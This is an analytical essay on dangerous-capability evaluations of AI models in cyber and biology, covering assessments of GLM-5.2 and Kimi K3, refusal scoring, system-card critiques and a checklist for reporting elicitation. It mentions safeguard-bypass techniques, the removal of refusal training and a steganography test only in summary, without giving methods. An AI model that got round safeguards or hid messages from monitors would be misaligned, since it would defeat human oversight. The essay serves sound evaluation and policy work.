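The formula has no term for the prompt or scaffold, so any loss from under-elicitation appears as a lack of ability. If a poor scaffold halved a model's odds of success on every task, the estimate would fall by about 120 points. The error bars on CAISI's charts reflect limited data and wouldn't account for this loss.

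By this measure, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model performed like leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which also tested a self-hosted copy, found that the model had strong technical skills, including in reverse engineering and building custom exploits.

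### What the Kimi K3 assessment found

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2 came out. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills within a week, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, plus or minus 0.9 points. The joint assessment doesn't explain the change. The change is too small to affect the ranking of the two models, but a benchmark's name doesn't fully identify the test that was run.

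The percentage also hides the most important difference between Kimi K3 and the leading models, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as making the software crash. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice, which Kimi K3 achieved in none of the 41 tasks and the most capable models achieved in 20 on average. If the 41 tasks are treated as independent samples of similar tasks, the 95% upper limit on Kimi K3's success rate in that set-up is about 7%.

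The evaluators also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest US models step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. For a dangerous capability evaluation, that single success is more informative than the average. The true success rate is uncertain, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 39%. Even at a 10% success rate, someone making five independent attempts would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize attempts that would trigger an alarm.

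These results are lower bounds on what someone with the weights could get the models to do. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusal training in place, and neither assessment reports any fine-tuning. The evaluators also ran only selected tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to host it, and the model's overall cyber estimate comes from ExploitBench alone.

The US models had an advantage in the capability tests because their developers' outer safeguards, such as filters, were switched off, though their built-in refusal training remained. Switching off these safeguards makes the comparison of underlying ability fairer, but the US scores come from a setup that the public can't normally use.

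### How refusals entered the results

The non-profit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, but Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

SaferAI concluded that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on cyber and biology tasks. The cyber comparison with Opus 4.7 must be based on other evidence than the unfinished benchmark, which can't support it. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the tasks, so training it to comply would have changed little on them. Training it in biology or hacking might still have raised its scores.

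CAISI found that GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how a request was framed. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests with a plainly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of technical work without stating a harmful aim. An evaluator who reported only one of these results could describe the safeguards as strong or nearly absent.

CAISI scored refusals on ExploitBench by counting how many messages a model completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, up to a maximum of 300. This method is useful for long tasks because a yes-or-no measure would treat a refusal at the first message the same as one at message 290, when the model may already have completed most of the task.

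For single requests, a language model judged whether each answer complied, and a separate measure counted the relevant keywords in it. Known techniques for bypassing safeguards often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI's biology test also measured compliance and detail, but CAISI states that the test didn't measure accuracy. A high score on that test therefore shows that the safeguards are weak, but not that the answers would work.

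### What governments ask for

Of the official documents, the European Union's code has the most direct rules on elicitation. It bases its standard on what relevant misuse actors could manage, so the standard rises as their methods improve, and a company can't meet it by running the released model once with a default prompt.

Public scorecards based on the code can measure something quite different. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine companies on the code's categories of risk. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, Z.ai scores 62.8, slightly above Google's 60.9. The tests for this category include harmful requests from HarmBench and the SOSBench benchmark, which lowers a model's score if its answer leaves the requester more capable.

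A model that refuses therefore gets a good grade regardless of its capabilities. The grades help compare how models behave as released, but they can't show that Z.ai's open models are safer than Google's closed ones once people can retrain the open ones. The code's rules on elicitation call for a separate capability test.

The UK AI Security Institute's protocol is more practical and treats elicitation as an experiment. The institute has also released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This saves money, but readers need to know the stopping rule, since stopping at a convenient moment can bias a score.

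In the United States, CAISI's assessments show what a government evaluator considers worth recording. Company participation has been largely voluntary. The Next Web described a White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, which reportedly didn't yet cover open ones. This gap is serious because developers can't recall open weights after releasing them.

### Do the published results support the conclusions?

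Critics of system cards have focused on claims that a model lacks an ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of OpenAI's card, finds several such claims unjustified, including one about steganography (hiding a message inside ordinary text). The reviewer was most confident in OpenAI's claim that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This is expected, because claims of inability also depend on how well the testers elicited the ability.

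Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result on its biology tests would have shown that Mythos 5.2 reaches CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for helping to produce new chemical or biological weapons. He agrees that the model probably doesn't reach it. But he compares the process to slowly boiling a frog, because each model does a little better than the last and none is judged to have reached the threshold.

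Stronger elicitation can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold if no cutoff was set in advance. If a better scaffold had raised the best feasibility score from 3 to 5, outsiders wouldn't know whether the decision should change. Trials with experts require some judgement, but a developer could still state beforehand which results would make it treat the threshold as crossed.

Anthropic has partly allowed for this uncertainty by strengthening its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the previous card, says the company concluded, without great confidence, that Mythos 5.1 made too many hard-to-catch mistakes to reach CB-2. Anthropic deployed heavy biological safeguards anyway. That is reasonable for a model on the company's own servers, but it wouldn't work for one with public weights.

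Comparing a new model with an earlier one can also repeat mistakes from the earlier assessment. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, part of the safety case is that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This avoids duplicate work, but any ability that testers missed in Fable 5 may be missing from both assessments. The comparison also requires equally good elicitation for both models, and Hardy and colleagues show that the choice of scaffold can change which model appears better.

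Some developers have improved their reporting. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss went beyond refusal rates, and OpenAI also dates changes to its cards. In September 2026, it updated some of Astra's alignment tests, put the new results in an appendix and added a note to the main text (OpenAI, 2026), so readers can tell when a score changed because the test changed.

Z.ai has disclosed much less. It compared GLM-5.2's coding ability with that of recent Claude models but, according to CAISI, published no results on cyberattack skills or safeguards. The Next Web reports that Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions. Outside tests are therefore almost the only public evidence on whether GLM-5.2 has dangerous capabilities.

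The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies partly on whether they disclose details such as the elicitation set-up and the baselines for each benchmark. Openness is worth rewarding, but a company could fully describe a poor set-up, so someone still has to judge whether the set-up matched what an attacker would do.

### What a report needs to include

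To make that judgement, an outside reader would need the following details:

- The exact checkpoint, its date and any compression, along with which safeguards were on. "Claude 5.2" would not be enough, because Fable and Mythos give users different things.
- Whether the evaluators tested a helpful-only, base or fine-tuned version, how they trained it, and how often it still refused.
- The system prompt, chat template and worked examples, and how the evaluators chose them. If they tried 20 prompts, the report should give the number and say whether the final score came from fresh questions.
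- The scaffold, tools and internet access, including any faults that interrupted the work.
- The limits on tokens, time and turns, the number of attempts, and the rule for stopping.
- How a person or program marked the answers, with separate counts for correct, wrong, refused, unreadable and cut-off responses. Partial credit needs its own explanation, as Kimi K3's 32% shows.
- A check that the set-up works, such as a reproduced score on a harmless benchmark that uses the same tools.
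- The number of tasks and the uncertainty in each score, with estimated results clearly marked. CAISI did this for a DeepSeek model's capture-the-flag score, which it calculated from only some of the exercises.
- Whether rival models and human experts had the same tools, time and help.
- The threshold and the type of attacker, both fixed before testing, and the allowance for ability that the tests may have missed.

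Evaluators can provide most of this without publishing hazardous material. CAISI kept its biology questions private but described what the test measured and how it configured the models. Detailed instructions for removing safeguards are harder to share safely, so evaluators can publish the cost, the amount of training data and the change in refusals, while a government institute or outside auditor checks the rest.
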